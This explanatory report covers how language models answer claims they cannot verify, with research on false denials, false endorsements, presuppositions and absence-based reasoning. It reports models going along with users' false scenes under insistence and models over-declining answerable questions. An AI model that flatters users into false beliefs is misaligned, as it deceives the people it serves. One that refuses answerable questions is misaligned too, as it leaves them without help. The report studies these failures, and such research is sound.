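# Claims an AI Model Cannot Verify: When to Deny, When to Confirm and When to Do Neither

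## Two ways to be wrong about something unverified

People ask chatbots about events, papers, products and illnesses that the underlying language model has no record of. The chatbot can then deny something real or confirm something made up. In January 2026, hours after US forces captured the Venezuelan president Nicolás Maduro, ChatGPT said the capture had not happened, according to CJR's *AI Chatbots Can Search the Web* (2026). In 2024 several chatbots described bixonimania as a real condition, though a Swedish medical researcher and her team had invented it, according to Smithsonian magazine's *Scientists Invented a Disease to Test Whether A.I. Knew It Was Fake*.

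ChatGPT's answer about Maduro was a *false denial*, a statement that something real does not exist or that something true did not happen. The answers about bixonimania were *false endorsements*, in which the chatbots confirmed, described or built on something invented or untrue. A model can also *withhold*, which means neither confirming nor denying a claim, and saying why. Anthropic's *System-Prompts für Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) asks for roughly this when a claim postdates the model's training and the model cannot search.

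### Where a model's answers come from

Developers first train a model on a huge collection of text, much of it from the web. The statements in it aren't labeled true or false, as OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) points out, so the model learns what fluent language looks like and picks up facts along the way. Later training teaches it to answer questions and follow instructions, but most of what it can recall comes from that first collection.

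A model's *training cutoff* is the date after which its training text contains little or nothing. Without other help, a model tends to answer as though nothing has happened since then. Simon Willison, who writes a blog about language models, gave an example in April 2026. Anthropic's instructions for an earlier Claude model had to state that Donald Trump was president, because the model would otherwise deny it. Willison attributes this to the cutoff combined with the model's correct knowledge that Trump had falsely claimed to win the 2020 election, which made the news that he was president look like the same false claim.

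The cutoff is also less exact than a single date suggests. *LLMLagBench* (2025) found several partial cutoffs in some models, possibly because developers add text at different stages of training. Models may also give a cutoff that is too early while generating false details about events well after the real one.

Coverage before the cutoff is uneven. The training text mentions a capital city constantly and a minor conference perhaps once. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) prove that, after its initial training, a model generates false statements at a rate at least roughly twice its error rate on the easier task of sorting statements into valid and invalid. Birthdays follow no pattern, so a model can't reliably sort them unless the right dates were in its training text. If 20% of the birthday facts in the training text appear there exactly once, the model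 should get at least 20% of birthday facts wrong. Whether a small conference or a rare drug exists seems to be a similar sort of fact, since the name alone rarely settles it.

A model can also store a fact and fail to produce it. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. They counted a fact as stored if the model could supply it when given the original passage up to that point. They counted it as known only if the model could answer differently worded questions about it in both directions, such as where Oasis played their first gig and which band played its first gig at that club. The strongest models stored 95–98% of the facts but could not recall 25–33% without first generating intermediate reasoning, and they recalled rare facts less often than popular ones. Developers are likely to favour Wikipedia in training,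 so models probably store a smaller share of facts about subjects with no page there.

Chatbots can add to what the model learned in training. With a search tool, the system fetches web pages and gives their text to the model along with the question. A developer can also supply text by hand. For example, Anthropic's *Prompt sistem Claude Opus 5* (2026) contains a short notice about events in June and July 2026, after that model's cutoff, with an instruction not to deny that they happened.

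All of this evidence is text, so a model can't directly check whether the disease, the comet or the paper exists. Web pages described bixonimania even though no one had it, and a product that went on sale last week may already have many customers without appearing in the training text.

### The vocabulary of the research

Most of the research uses the term *hallucination*, which here means a fluent statement by a model that the facts or its sources do not support. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026), following Huang and colleagues, separates conflicts with the facts of the world from conflicts with the text or instructions the model received. A false denial caused by an old training cutoff conflicts with the facts. If the model's search results included a correct news report of the event, the denial also conflicts with the supplied text. A confident denial of something real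 fits the definition as well as an invention does, although people mostly use "hallucination" for inventions.

*Calibration* is the match between how sure a model is, or sounds, and how often it is right. A model that is 60% sure of each answer, and right on 60% of them, is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence scores can't help pick out the wrong answers because they are all the same. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (Yona, Geva and Matias, 2026) uses this example to separate calibration from *discrimination*, the ability to give right answers higher confidence than wrong ones. A model needs discrimination to choose between confirming and denying a claim.

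Makers of benchmarks (standard test sets) use the word *abstention* for any reply that does not answer the question. The term often covers both "I don't know whether that exists" and "that doesn't exist". This does little harm on a test made entirely of invented names. When the name is real, however, the first reply is withholding and the second is a false denial, and an abstention rate does not distinguish between them.

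### Six outcomes

A claim is true or false, and the model can confirm it, withhold judgment, or deny it. The table shows the six combinations and what the person asking loses in each.

| The model's reply | The claim is true | The claim is false |
|---|---|---|
| Confirms | Correct. No cost, if the details the model adds are also right. | False endorsement. The asker may cite, buy or install something that does not exist, and now has what looks like a second source for it. |
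| Withholds | The asker loses time and has to check elsewhere. | The asker has to check elsewhere, and has no warning beyond the lack of confirmation. |
| Denies | False denial. The asker may give up a true belief, stop looking, or lose trust in a source that was right. | Correct. The asker avoids a mistake, if the model does not add a false correction. |

The "correct" cells have conditions because a model can rightly decline to treat something invented as real and still say something false in the same reply. For *PhantomBench*, Jung and Gonen (2026) built more than 60,000 invented terms and names by recombining pieces of real ones, then read 64 replies in which models had properly declined to treat them as real. In 17% of those replies, the model went on to state something false about a related subject. One model doubted an invented "Delta Air train crash" and then made up another train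 incident.

A false denial can do more harm than leaving someone wrong about one fact. Some chatbot replies to the Maduro question also suggested that the asker had fallen for misinformation, and CJR argues that such replies risk persuading people that someone has manipulated them. If a chatbot neither confirms nor denies a claim, the user has to check it elsewhere, which takes about the same effort whether the claim is true or false. That makes withholding a minor mistake, though a chatbot that withholds every time is not much use.

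### Why the errors trade off

Suppose a model could only confirm or deny that something exists, and decided by how familiar its name was. It would have to confirm names above some threshold of familiarity and deny those below it. Raising the threshold would make the model reject more invented names, but also more real ones that are obscure or new, and lowering it would make the model accept more of both.

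This causes problems mainly with rare real names, which sit closer to invented names on the scale than famous ones do. Jung and Gonen compared abstention rates on invented and real names across 64 combinations of model, question type and dataset. The correlation was 0.78 when the real names were rare and 0.31 when they were common. The three small models that abstained most on invented names also tended to abstain more on common, real concepts, so part of their good result may come from a general tendency to decline. The trade-off is not total, since many of the models abstained far more on invented names than on common ones.

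Developers push models both towards guessing and towards saying "I don't know". Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or a blank, so a guess can only help. Kalai and colleagues argue that years of optimising for such tests have taught models to bluff. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) describes changing the reward for "I don't know" as a direct control over the trade-off between accuracy and fewer hallucinations. At the extreme, a model could avoid all errors by answering "I don't know" to every question.

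Yona and colleagues used simulated data to estimate how many right answers a model loses by being cautious. A well-calibrated model starts with 25% of its answers wrong and withholds its least confident answers until only 5% of the remaining ones are wrong. In doing so, it also withholds 52% of its right answers. The simulated model has an AUROC of 0.71. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer gets a higher confidence score than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. Published figures for realistic factual questions mostly run from 0.70 to 0.85. At 0.85 the model still loses about 28% of its right answers, and the loss falls below 5% only from about 0.95 up. If the model denied the claims it was unsure of instead of withholding them, it would falsely deny the ones that were true.

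### What loosens it

Better discrimination between true and false claims lowers both error rates, and some evidence suggests it can improve even on claims a model knows nothing about. Guo, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *A misinformation playbook sharpens judgement without breeding cynicism*, had two models rate how believable they found 240 false and 40 true claims, on a scale from 1 to 7, about events after October 2023, the cutoff of the main model tested. One briefing described the persuasion tricks common in misinformation. On the claims where Gemini 2.5 Flash reported no factual basis, this briefing lowered its rating of the true ones from 5.26 to 4.82 but did not lower its rating of the false ones, so the model became more suspicious without getting better at telling them apart. When the researchers added a reminder that persuasive wording does not make a claim false, ratings of true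 claims rose and ratings of false claims fell. GPT-4o-mini, given the same full briefing, raised its rating of all the true claims from 4.03 to 4.69 and lowered its rating of all the false ones from 3.25 to 2.63.

Some of the gain may come from distinguishing machine-written prose from newsroom prose, because a language model wrote all the false claims, while the researchers compiled the true ones from news outlets and official sources. The result also doesn't apply to a bare question about an asteroid or a software package, which contains no rhetoric to analyze.

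Searching eases the trade-off between the two errors because the model can rely on evidence instead of familiarity. Jung and Gonen noticed that commercial chatbots with web search often handle invented names better, probably because the search finds nothing. They also warn that searches in languages other than English may find nothing even when the thing exists. Yona and colleagues add that a model still needs some sense of its own uncertainty to decide when to search and how far to trust the result.

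It also helps to allow a third answer, which is to decline. On SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, OpenAI compared two of its older models. The o4-mini model declined 1% of the questions, got 24% right and 75% wrong. The gpt-5-thinking-mini model declined 52%, got 22% right and 26% wrong. It made far fewer errors with a loss of only two points of accuracy, which seems a much smaller loss than in the simulation, probably because the starting points differ. A model that is wrong three times out of four has many bad guesses to drop, and once the easy ones are gone, avoiding further errors means losing more correct answers. The comparison is also loose because these are two different models. *KGHaluBench* (2026) shows the drawback of declining, as several models left about half of its questions unanswered. It recommends that a model that declines also tell people how to find reliable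 information themselves.

Instead of declining, a model can give an answer and mark it as uncertain. Yona and colleagues would rather have a model do this with answers it is 60% confident in, because declining would also withhold the correct ones. This works only if the hedges vary with the model's actual confidence, because readers can't tell which claims are more doubtful if every sentence is hedged.

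### Three senses of "unverifiable"

Some claims are unverifiable in principle because no evidence that anyone could collect would settle them. An example is a claim about what a medieval ploughman was humming on a particular morning, if nobody wrote it down. OpenAI similarly says that some real-world questions are inherently unanswerable, whatever a model's size or search tools. The honest reply to such questions is that nobody can know.

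For far more claims, the evidence exists or soon will, but this model cannot reach it now, because the event came after its training cutoff and it has no search tool, or because the only record is in a private archive. A person with a browser or library access might be able to check in a minute. So the model's reply should be that it cannot check the claim, not that there is no evidence for it.

Other claims are unverified only because the model has not checked them, though it could. This happens more than one might expect because, as CJR notes, chat platforms with web search do not run it for every query. Withholding is a poor answer when a search would take seconds.

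To reply well, a model must first find the claim, which is often embedded in a question about something else. It must then judge what its failure to recognise the subject proves and how far it can rely on its own confidence. Next it must search, read the results, decide whether to deny, confirm or withhold judgement, and put that decision into words. These steps vary for citations, documents, products, software packages and astronomical objects. Developers then need tests and training that catch both errors. The last question is which stance the evidence supports.

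## Finding the claim inside the question

Someone who hears of a Melbourne Screams Short Film Festival is more likely to ask a chatbot when it takes place than whether it exists. The question about the date still contains the claim that the festival exists, and a model that answers with a date has already accepted that claim. Jung and Gonen invented this festival's name for PhantomBench by combining pieces of real festival names.

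### What a question takes for granted

Linguists call an unstated claim of this kind a *presupposition*. In the everyday sense, as Simons (2010) notes in *Presupposing*, to presuppose something is to take it for granted. The classic example is "The present King of France is bald", said when France has no king. Bertrand Russell argued in 1905 that the sentence is false because it asserts, in part, that there is a king. P. F. Strawson replied in 1950 that the speaker presupposes that there is a king rather than asserting it, and that since there is none, the question of whether the sentence is true or false does not arise. According to Kissine and Pantazi, in *Pragmatic Accommodation*, nearly all later theories hold that an utterance can't count as true or false until its presupposition is established.

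Denying a claim can leave its presupposition unchallenged. Someone who says "The King of France is not bald" still seems to accept that there is a king. A chatbot could likewise reply that the Melbourne festival has no fixed date, which sounds cautious but implies that the festival exists. Jung and Gonen have a category for such replies, which they count as a form of abstention.

People usually accept presuppositions without question. If a colleague says she has to fetch her sister from the station, nobody asks her to prove first that she has a sister. The philosopher David Lewis called this *accommodation*. In *Scorekeeping in a Language Game* (1979), he wrote that a missing presupposition "springs into existence" when someone says something that requires it.

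Accommodation has a limit. Listeners may accept a presupposition that fills a gap in what they know, but *Philosophy of Language*, a set of MIT lecture notes, questions whether they would also give up something they already believed. A model that has never come across the festival's name has such a gap, because nothing it learned contradicts the festival's existence. Presuppositions that clash with well-known facts seem easier to catch. *MultiHoax* (Shafiei, Saffari and Moosavi, 2025) reports that recent models have little trouble with a question about the usual colour of human wings, which earlier models got wrong.

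### Sixty thousand invented names

Jung and Gonen described PhantomBench in a June 2026 paper that they later revised. The benchmark contains 62,411 invented names, of which 36,901 are technical terms from medicine, science and law. The other 25,510 are names of what the researchers call entities, which are particular things such as festivals, elections, battles and books.

To make a term, a program first cut real words at common prefixes and suffixes and joined the pieces, so that "enteric" and "macromolecule" became "entermolecule". It then replaced half the words of a real term with words from a pool of real and blended ones, which turned "nuclear chemistry" into "entermolecule chemistry". To make an entity name, it combined a phrase that recurs in many names of one type, such as "Methods in" for conferences, with a rarer phrase from the same category, which produced names like "Methods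 in Intelligent Human".

The program produced 109,573 candidates. The researchers searched for each one in Dolma, an open collection of 3.4 billion documents, and removed the 31,001 (28%) that appeared at least once. Most of those appeared at least three times. People had already written these mechanical recombinations, though not always as names, so a model that denied every name that looks like a mash-up would probably deny plenty of real things.

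Dolma stops in 2023, and something absent from it may still exist. To check, the researchers had Gemini 2.5 Flash search the web for 2,260 of the names, and it flagged 104 (4.6%) as real. Removing those barely changed the results.

For each name, the researchers asked whether it exists, what it means, when it began or took place, and where. For some of the terms, they also asked about the word's origin, its applications and related concepts. A judge model decided whether each reply was an abstention, and the researchers counted all other replies as hallucinations. For invented names, a hallucination in this sense is close to what this report calls false endorsement.

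Six small open models answered questions about the whole collection. On average, they hallucinated in 16.2% of replies when asked whether the thing exists and in 33.4% when asked what it means. The researchers tested other models on smaller sets. The table gives some of their results for 1,060 invented terms, as the percentage of replies that treated the term as real.

| Model | Does it exist? | What does it mean? | When? | Where? |
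|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 14.3 | 26.4 | 0.9 | 3.6 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 10.9 | 50.9 | 5.9 | 21.5 |
| Qwen 3 14B | 3.2 | 8.0 | 1.8 | 3.3 |
| Qwen 3 32B | 3.8 | 13.7 | 6.9 | 14.1 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 33.3 | 87.3 | 69.3 | 85.3 |
| DeepSeek-R1 32B | 9.4 | 67.0 | 43.1 | 59.0 |
| GPT-OSS 20B, low reasoning | 4.1 | 54.8 | 55.0 | 72.7 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 6.8 | 37.0 | 7.0 | 19.2 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 6.3 | 41.6 | 14.1 | 27.1 |

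Jung and Gonen conclude that models fabricate more when a question presupposes that the thing exists, but presupposition can't be the whole explanation. "When was X introduced?" takes X for granted at least as firmly as "What does X mean?", yet Gemini 3.6 Flash hallucinated about a third as often on dates as on meanings. Llama 3.1 8B even did better on dates than on the direct question about existence. The researchers suggest that a question about a date or place constrains the answer more, while many different meanings would sound plausible. A model can also put together a meaning for a compound name like "urodynamic carotid stenosis" from its parts, but nothing in the name suggests a year.

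### What size, reasoning and caution do

Neither larger nor newer models were reliably better. In the Qwen 3 family, hallucination mostly fell as the models grew from 1.7 to 14 billion parameters, then rose again at 32 billion. Gemini 3.6 Flash did worse than Gemini 3.5 Flash in seven of eight comparisons, which covered four questions, each asked about both terms and entities.

Specialist training had mixed effects. MedGemma, a medical version of Gemma 3 4B, lowered the rate on invented medical terms from 90% to 47%. A medical version of Mistral 7B raised that rate from 67% to 76%, and a legal version raised the rate on legal terms from 64% to 90%.

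Models that write out reasoning before they answer did well on the direct question and badly on the others. More reasoning seemed to help GPT-OSS 20B, whose rate on meanings fell from 54.8% at the low reasoning setting to 41.0% at medium. But at medium, the model often ran out of room before answering. It finished 80% of its replies about meanings and only a quarter of those about places. The researchers counted only finished replies, so the rates at the two settings are not based on the same names.

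Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Qwen 3 8B are the three small models mentioned earlier that also tended to decline more questions about common, real names. Llama 3.1 8B's low figures for dates and places may therefore partly reflect a general tendency to decline questions.

The models abstained on invented and rare names at related rates and in similar ways. Jung and Gonen counted a name as rare if it appeared no more than 15 times in Dolma, and as common if it appeared at least 500 times. They sorted abstentions into five kinds, such as admitting ignorance, suggesting a typing error or asking for context. For the typical model, 9% of the abstentions on invented names would have to change category to match the mix for rare names, compared with 43% to match the mix for common names. A user therefore can't learn much about whether a name is invented or just rare from how a model abstains.

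Models also sometimes answered about a real thing with a similar name, without mentioning the switch. When asked about "deathinducing excitation", one described the real death-inducing signaling complex. This might be harder to notice than an invented detail, because everything in the answer could be true of the real thing.

### Names that follow the rules

Biological names offer a stricter test of how far a name's form misleads a model, because an invented species name can follow every convention. A species name has two parts, the genus and then the species. In *Assessing LLM Knowledge Calibration for Microbial Taxonomy*, Münch, Safaei and colleagues made up 200 names for bacteria in four sets of 50, graded by realism. The first set pairs English words, as in "Blue Apple", and the second pairs Latin words. The third adds an invented species name to a real genus, as in "Escherichia phantasmus",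 and the fourth adds a real species name to an invented genus.

The researchers asked 57 models how much they knew about each bacterium: limited, intermediate or extensive. Two of the three versions of the question also let the model answer that no information was available. The best models claimed intermediate or extensive knowledge in at most 0.5% of replies, and the worst in about 65%. If "limited" also counts as a false claim, the range becomes roughly 0.5% to 92%. The second range is harder to interpret because, in the third version, "limited" was the lowest level a model could choose without refusing.

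The best results here look far better than those on PhantomBench, but the task is easier. Münch and colleagues asked directly about the model's knowledge, which prompts it to consider whether it has any. They didn't ask, as a microbiologist would, where *Escherichia phantasmus* lives or which antibiotics kill it. They also asked models how much they knew about thousands of real species, and compared the answers with the number of Google results for each species to see whether models claim more knowledge when more information is online.

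### False details about familiar films

A model can also accept a false presupposition about something it knows well. Dutta, Datta and colleagues (2025), in *What About the Scene with the Hitler Reference?*, tested this with a method called HAUNT. Five models each wrote two true and two false statements per title for 1,000 popular films and 1,000 novels. The models then labelled the statements true, false or unknown without seeing the original labels. Finally, a simulated user chatted with each model about a title and described the model's own two false statements as favourite scenes.

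With films, DeepSeek's model went along with the false scenes 64.6% of the time and Gemini 2.5 Flash 58.7%, compared with 13.3% for GPT-5 and 11.2% for Grok 4. Claude Opus 4 rarely agreed. These gaps did not come from differences in knowledge. Grok, Gemini and DeepSeek each labelled between 90% and 92% of the film statements correctly, leaving aside those they marked unknown, and in most failures the model had itself labelled the scene false. Some of the "false" statements may have been true, since the researchers did not check them all against the films, but that could explain only a small part of rates near 60%.

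In a simpler test, the user asked about "the scene with the Hitler reference" in each film. Dutta and colleagues estimate that 11.6% of the films contain a spoken reference to Hitler. Averaged over 12 versions of the models, the chatbot confirmed that the scene existed for 40.9% of the films. When the user then said they meant the scene with an explicit reference to Hitler, the share rose to 53.3%.

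Claude Opus 4 confirmed only 9.2% of references, below the true share, so even if all its confirmations were right, it failed to confirm some references that are there. A low rate of agreement is reassuring only if the model still agrees when the user is right.

All these models date from 2025 or earlier. The researchers caution, in RIT's *Research reveals which popular generative AI chatbots lie*, that the web version of a chatbot may behave differently from the version developers use. But other research has also found the effect of insistence. *Evaluating Reasoning Models for Queries with Presuppositions* (2026) cites earlier work on health questions, in which models agreed more often with false claims when the question presupposed them more strongly.

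### Splitting the question

An obvious remedy is to turn the presupposition into a separate question. Suppose someone asks, "When was the pericline circuit introduced?" The model first rewrites this as "Is there a pericline circuit?" and moves on to the date only if the answer is yes. Otherwise, it addresses the doubt about the circuit and gives no date.

Based on PhantomBench's figures, this should help Gemini 3.6 Flash, which accepted 6.3% of invented terms when asked whether they exist but supplied dates or origins for 14.1%. It would help Llama 3.1 8B less, since that model was already better at declining to give a date than at answering whether a term exists.

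The first question can also get a wrong "no". *Don't 'Well, Actually' Me Unless You Know What You're Talking About* (Wang, Shwartz and Gonen, 2026) compared several ways of catching false presuppositions, using Gemini 3 Flash and a few small open models. One of its test sets was Cancer-Myth, a collection of patient questions based on common myths about cancer. A language model wrote the questions and physicians checked them. Zhu, Chen and colleagues, who created the set, had found in *Cancer-Myth* that models often overlook the false presuppositions in such questions.

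When Gemini 3 Flash answered directly, without added evidence, it fully corrected 29% of the false presuppositions and answered all the ordinary questions normally. The researchers then had it list each question's presuppositions and check them one by one before answering. It fully corrected 57%, but gave fully normal answers to only 63% of the ordinary questions. In another method, they asked the model whether the question contained a false assumption. It corrected 92% of the false presuppositions, but 94% of its replies to ordinary questions wrongly said or implied that something in the question was false.

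Wang and colleagues trace the problem to the checking step. When given the presuppositions one at a time, Gemini 3 Flash rejected 93% of the false ones about cancer but accepted only 33% of the true ones. On general-knowledge questions, it accepted 74% of the true presuppositions, and 76% with web search.

The instructions for this step seem partly to blame, because they required a one-word answer, "true" or "false", which left a model no way to say that it couldn't confirm a presupposition. Some presuppositions also lost their context when the researchers wrote them out. In one question, a man says that his wife's oncologist recommended ending her pregnancy before cancer treatment. The researchers wrote the presupposition as a much broader claim, that doctors recommend this for breast cancer treatment, which a careful checker might well reject.

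So the rewritten question should allow the answers yes, no and "I can't tell". The trade-off also looks less severe when developers account for questions both with and without false presuppositions. Wang and colleagues used a program to improve Gemini's instructions on both kinds. The resulting prompt raised full corrections on Cancer-Myth from 29% to 50%, and 96% of the ordinary questions still got a fully normal answer.

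Splitting the claim from the question is harder when the wording doesn't state the false claim outright. One of the 700 questions in MultiHoax asks which Iranian won the 125 kg freestyle wrestling at the first Olympics where Zahra Nemati was Iran's flag bearer. A model has to work out that these were the 2016 Games in Rio before it can discover that no Iranian won that event. The six models that Shafiei and colleagues tested in 2025 did poorly on such questions. But the correct option was always "I do not know", so a model that found the false claim would get the same mark as one that just didn't know the answer.

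Shafiei and colleagues also left out premises that may become true later, such as the existence of an unreleased television season. This makes the test more stable, but a model with a training cutoff often encounters such premises.

### What the asker's word is worth

Every PhantomBench question wrongly assumes that something exists, but what ordinary users take for granted is usually true. Wang and colleagues read 100 questions from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT, and judged that about 13% contained a false presupposition. Earlier researchers found 21% among search queries and 25% among questions on a Reddit forum. These figures cover false presuppositions of every kind, so questions about things that don't exist are presumably rarer.

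This gives a model some reason to believe that an unfamiliar name refers to something real, but the 13% doesn't apply directly to such names. With 100 questions, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from about 8% to 21%. The annotators also discarded questions they couldn't judge, for example because they lacked the expertise, and these probably included many of the obscure names a model wouldn't recognise. Most questions are about familiar things, so the share of invented names is probably higher among questions that mention something the model doesn't recognise. The next section explains how to combine the two kinds of evidence.

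The strength of a question as evidence also depends on how the asker learned the name. Someone who has the product on their desk or attended the conference is in a good position to know that it exists. Someone who asks "What is bixonimania?" may only have seen the word on a web page or in another chatbot's answer, so the question is good evidence that the name is in circulation but much weaker evidence that the disease is real.

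A user's confidence alone adds little evidence for a claim. In the Hitler test, the user's second message only repeated the first more firmly, but more of the models accepted it. The user could have given useful evidence by saying where the scene comes in the film or quoting a line from it. Even those details could still be wrong, because people misremember films.

In the question about the oncologist, the man is a good source on what the oncologist told him about his wife, but a much weaker one on what doctors recommend in general. The model can accept his account of that conversation and answer his question about how to find a surrogacy agency without endorsing the general claim.

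## What not recognising something proves

The philosopher Sanford Goldberg once told a friend that extreme global poverty had fallen a great deal over two decades. The friend confidently denied it, reasoning that he would have heard about it by now if it were true. Goldberg writes in the Illinois Times that poverty had in fact fallen, but the news had received little coverage.

A chatbot makes much the same inference when it denies that a festival exists because the model doesn't recognise the name. Sometimes the inference is good. Goldberg hasn't heard that the Eiffel Tower has collapsed, so he concludes that it probably hasn't. News of a collapse would have reached him, whereas news about poverty never reached his friend.

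### "I would have heard about it by now"

A person may conclude that something didn't happen because she doesn't remember hearing about it and believes she would have heard if it had. Goldberg analyses this reasoning in *If that were true I would have heard about it by now* (2011) and in an earlier book, *Relying on Others*. Palermos (2015), in *Spreading the Credit*, quotes five conditions that Goldberg considers enough, together, for such a belief to count as knowledge. Goldberg was writing about people, but a language model can also fail to meet each of these conditions.

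| Goldberg's condition | How a language model can fail it |
|---|---|
| Some people tend to report on matters of this sort. | Nobody writes publicly about a company's internal software. |
| Those people reliably discover and publish the truth. | The town's only newspaper closed years ago. |
| They have had enough time to do so. | The event happened after the training cutoff, or just before it. |
| The hearer has come across no report. | The training text contained a report, but the model can't recall it. |
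| The hearer would come across a report if there were one. | The report is behind a paywall, or in a language that makes up little of the training text. |

Goldberg's friend was mistaken about coverage, and Goldberg thinks many people make a similar mistake about local news because they still expect the coverage they had before so many outlets closed. The philosopher Axel Gelfert adds that news must spread beyond the source that first picks it up. Pedersen and Kallestrup (2013), in *The epistemology of absence-based inference*, agree, though they think their own version of Goldberg's conditions already implies this. Spread probably matters more for a language model than for a person, because models recall rarely mentioned facts less reliably than popular ones, whereas someone can remember a friend's wedding from a single invitation.

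The same inference can be reliable in one situation and unreliable in another. Goldberg imagines two people who are exactly alike inside, but one lives where the press covers a subject well, and the other where it doesn't. A language model can move from the first situation to the second without changing. Shortly after its training cutoff, it is fairly safe to assume that its information about who is president of Venezuela is current. A year later, that assumption is much riskier.

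Palermos objects that Goldberg's account ends up depending on the individual, because the belief is justified only if she has a good sense of how well her sources cover the subject. For a chatbot, that sense must include the age of its information. A model given its training cutoff and today's date can infer that it has probably missed things.

### Arguments from ignorance

Logicians call a broader form of this reasoning the *argument from ignorance*, which means concluding that a claim is false because nobody has shown it to be true, or true because nobody has shown it to be false. Hahn, Oaksford and Bayindir note that textbooks have treated it as a fallacy since John Locke. Scientists nevertheless routinely draw conclusions from negative evidence.

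Walton's *Arguments from Ignorance* discusses both reasonable and fallacious uses of such arguments. One of his case studies is the hunt for communists under the US senator Joseph McCarthy, who kept one government employee on his list of suspects partly because nothing in the files disproved the man's communist connections. Irving Copi's 1953 logic textbook has a better argument, that it is reasonable to conclude someone isn't a communist if a serious FBI investigation finds no evidence that he is.

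According to *Conceptualizing Fallacies* (2002), Walton considers the argument reasonable if evidence would have turned up had the claim been true. The FBI case meets this condition because the FBI would probably have found something. McCarthy's argument needed a different premise, that the files would contain a disproof if the man were innocent, but files rarely contain one.

A chatbot makes McCarthy's mistake if it confirms that a festival exists because nothing in its training data contradicts the claim. Even if the festival didn't exist, hardly anyone would have written that it didn't. Arguments from ignorance can therefore lead to false confirmations as well as false denials.

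Whether evidence "would have turned up" is a matter of degree. A Bayesian approach treats beliefs as probabilities and adjusts them as evidence comes in, so an argument from ignorance can be strong or weak. Fifty trials that find no harm from a drug are better evidence of its safety than one small trial with the same result. *A Bayesian approach to the argument from ignorance* (Oaksford and Hahn, 2004) argues that the standard textbook examples are simply weak arguments of this kind. *The rationality of informal argumentation* (Hahn and Oaksford, 2007) applies the same idea to other supposed fallacies, such as begging the question.

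If finding a piece of evidence would make a claim more probable, failing to find it must make the claim less probable, though perhaps only slightly. An essay on the site Read the Sequences explains that this is because the claim's probability before anyone looks is a weighted average of its probability if the evidence appears and its probability if it doesn't. The slogan "absence of evidence is not evidence of absence" overlooks this. Donald Rumsfeld, then US defence secretary, used it to answer critics who pointed out that there was no evidence of weapons of mass destruction in Iraq. The philosopher Elliott Sober argues that the slogan can't be literally true and that, read charitably, it means absence of evidence is usually not *much* evidence of absence.

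*There is More to an Argumentum Ad Ignorantiam than Epistemic Considerations* maintains that some arguments from ignorance may persuade for non-epistemic reasons. A court that acquits for lack of evidence need not assume that evidence of guilt would have surfaced, because the rule requiring proof of guilt is there to protect innocent people. Similarly, a chatbot might advise against swallowing a pill it can't identify without saying that no such medicine exists.

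### Closed and open worlds

Database designers have to decide what a missing entry means. Reiter (1977), in *On Closed World Data Bases*, describes an airline database that lists every flight and the cities it connects. If the database has no entry for Air Canada flight 103 between Vancouver and Toulouse, a user can conclude that the flight doesn't connect those cities. This conclusion relies on the *closed-world assumption* that anything the database neither lists nor implies is false. Under the *open-world assumption*, a missing entry leaves the question undecided.

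The closed-world assumption saves a lot of work because negative facts usually far outnumber positive ones. One of Reiter's examples has four teachers and three students, with four entries for who teaches whom. A complete open-world database would need eight more entries for who does *not* teach whom. Without them, an open-world system can't identify any teacher who doesn't teach student B, while a closed-world system correctly identifies two.

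The closed-world assumption treats anything missing from a database as false, which is only reliable if the database has no gaps. An airline's list of its own flights can meet that condition because the airline decides which flights exist. Training text can't meet it for festivals, diseases or wars, since nobody compiled it as a complete list of any of them. A model that says "there is no such festival" only because it doesn't recognise the name is applying the closed-world assumption to its training text.

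*OWL model of clinical trial eligibility criteria compatible with partially-known information* (Dameron, Besana and colleagues, 2013) studies this mistake in software that matches patients to clinical trials. Software that treats whatever it can't prove as false rejects too many patients, because it doesn't distinguish those who don't qualify from those whose records are too incomplete to tell. Across 286 prostate cancer cases discussed at meetings in Rennes, about 59% of the values were unknown.

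Reiter also shows that the closed-world assumption can lead to contradictions. Suppose a database records that either Ann or Bob won an election, but not which of them. It has no entry for Ann's victory or for Bob's, so the assumption implies that neither won, which contradicts the record. Reiter proves that this can't happen in a consistent database that contains no either-or facts of this sort. But language models learn many such facts. A model whose training ended before a two-candidate election may know that one of the candidates will win, yet if it reasoned under the closed-world assumption, it would deny that either did.

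A model following a strict open-world policy could almost never deny anything, because people seldom write down that something doesn't exist. It would have to withhold judgement on whether France and Spain fought a war in 2015, even though newspapers across Europe would have covered such a war.

### How far non-recognition moves the odds

Probabilities can describe any position between these two policies. Let *r* be the chance that a model recognises a real thing of a given kind, and *f* the chance that an invented thing of that kind seems familiar to it. The model then fails to recognise a real thing with probability 1 − *r* and an invented one with probability 1 − *f*.

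By Bayes' theorem, the probability that the thing is real, given that the model doesn't recognise it, is

P(real) × (1 − r) ÷ P(not recognised).

The probability that it is invented is

P(invented) × (1 − f) ÷ P(not recognised).

Dividing the first by the second cancels P(not recognised). What remains is a rule for the odds, meaning the probability that the thing is real divided by the probability that it is invented:

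**new odds = old odds × (1 − r) / (1 − f)**

The fraction is a *likelihood ratio*, the probability of the evidence if the claim is true divided by its probability if the claim is false. When r is 1, the model recognises every real thing of this kind, so the ratio is zero and an unrecognised name must be invented, as in a closed world. When r equals f, the ratio is 1 and failing to recognise a name is not evidence either way, as in an open world.

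Goldberg's conditions help explain why r, the chance that the model recognises a real festival, can be lower than it seems. Suppose there is a 90% chance that someone wrote about the festival, and the same chance at each later step: that the report came out before the cutoff, that the developer collected it, and that the model can recall it. Each step is likely, but r is only about 66%. If f, the chance that the model seems to recognise an invented festival, is 0.05, and the festival was initially as likely to be real as invented, there is still a 27% chance that an unrecognised festival is real.

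The table works through three cases, using illustrative numbers and f = 0.05 throughout. The famous thing might be a large war in 2015, with r = 0.95, and the obscure one a regional film festival, with r = 0.2. The third is a phone that went on sale after the cutoff. The model could not have learned about it, so its name seems familiar only as often as an invented one would, and r = f.

| Probability that it is real, before considering recognition | Famous, before the cutoff | Obscure, before the cutoff | After the cutoff |
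|---|---|---|---|
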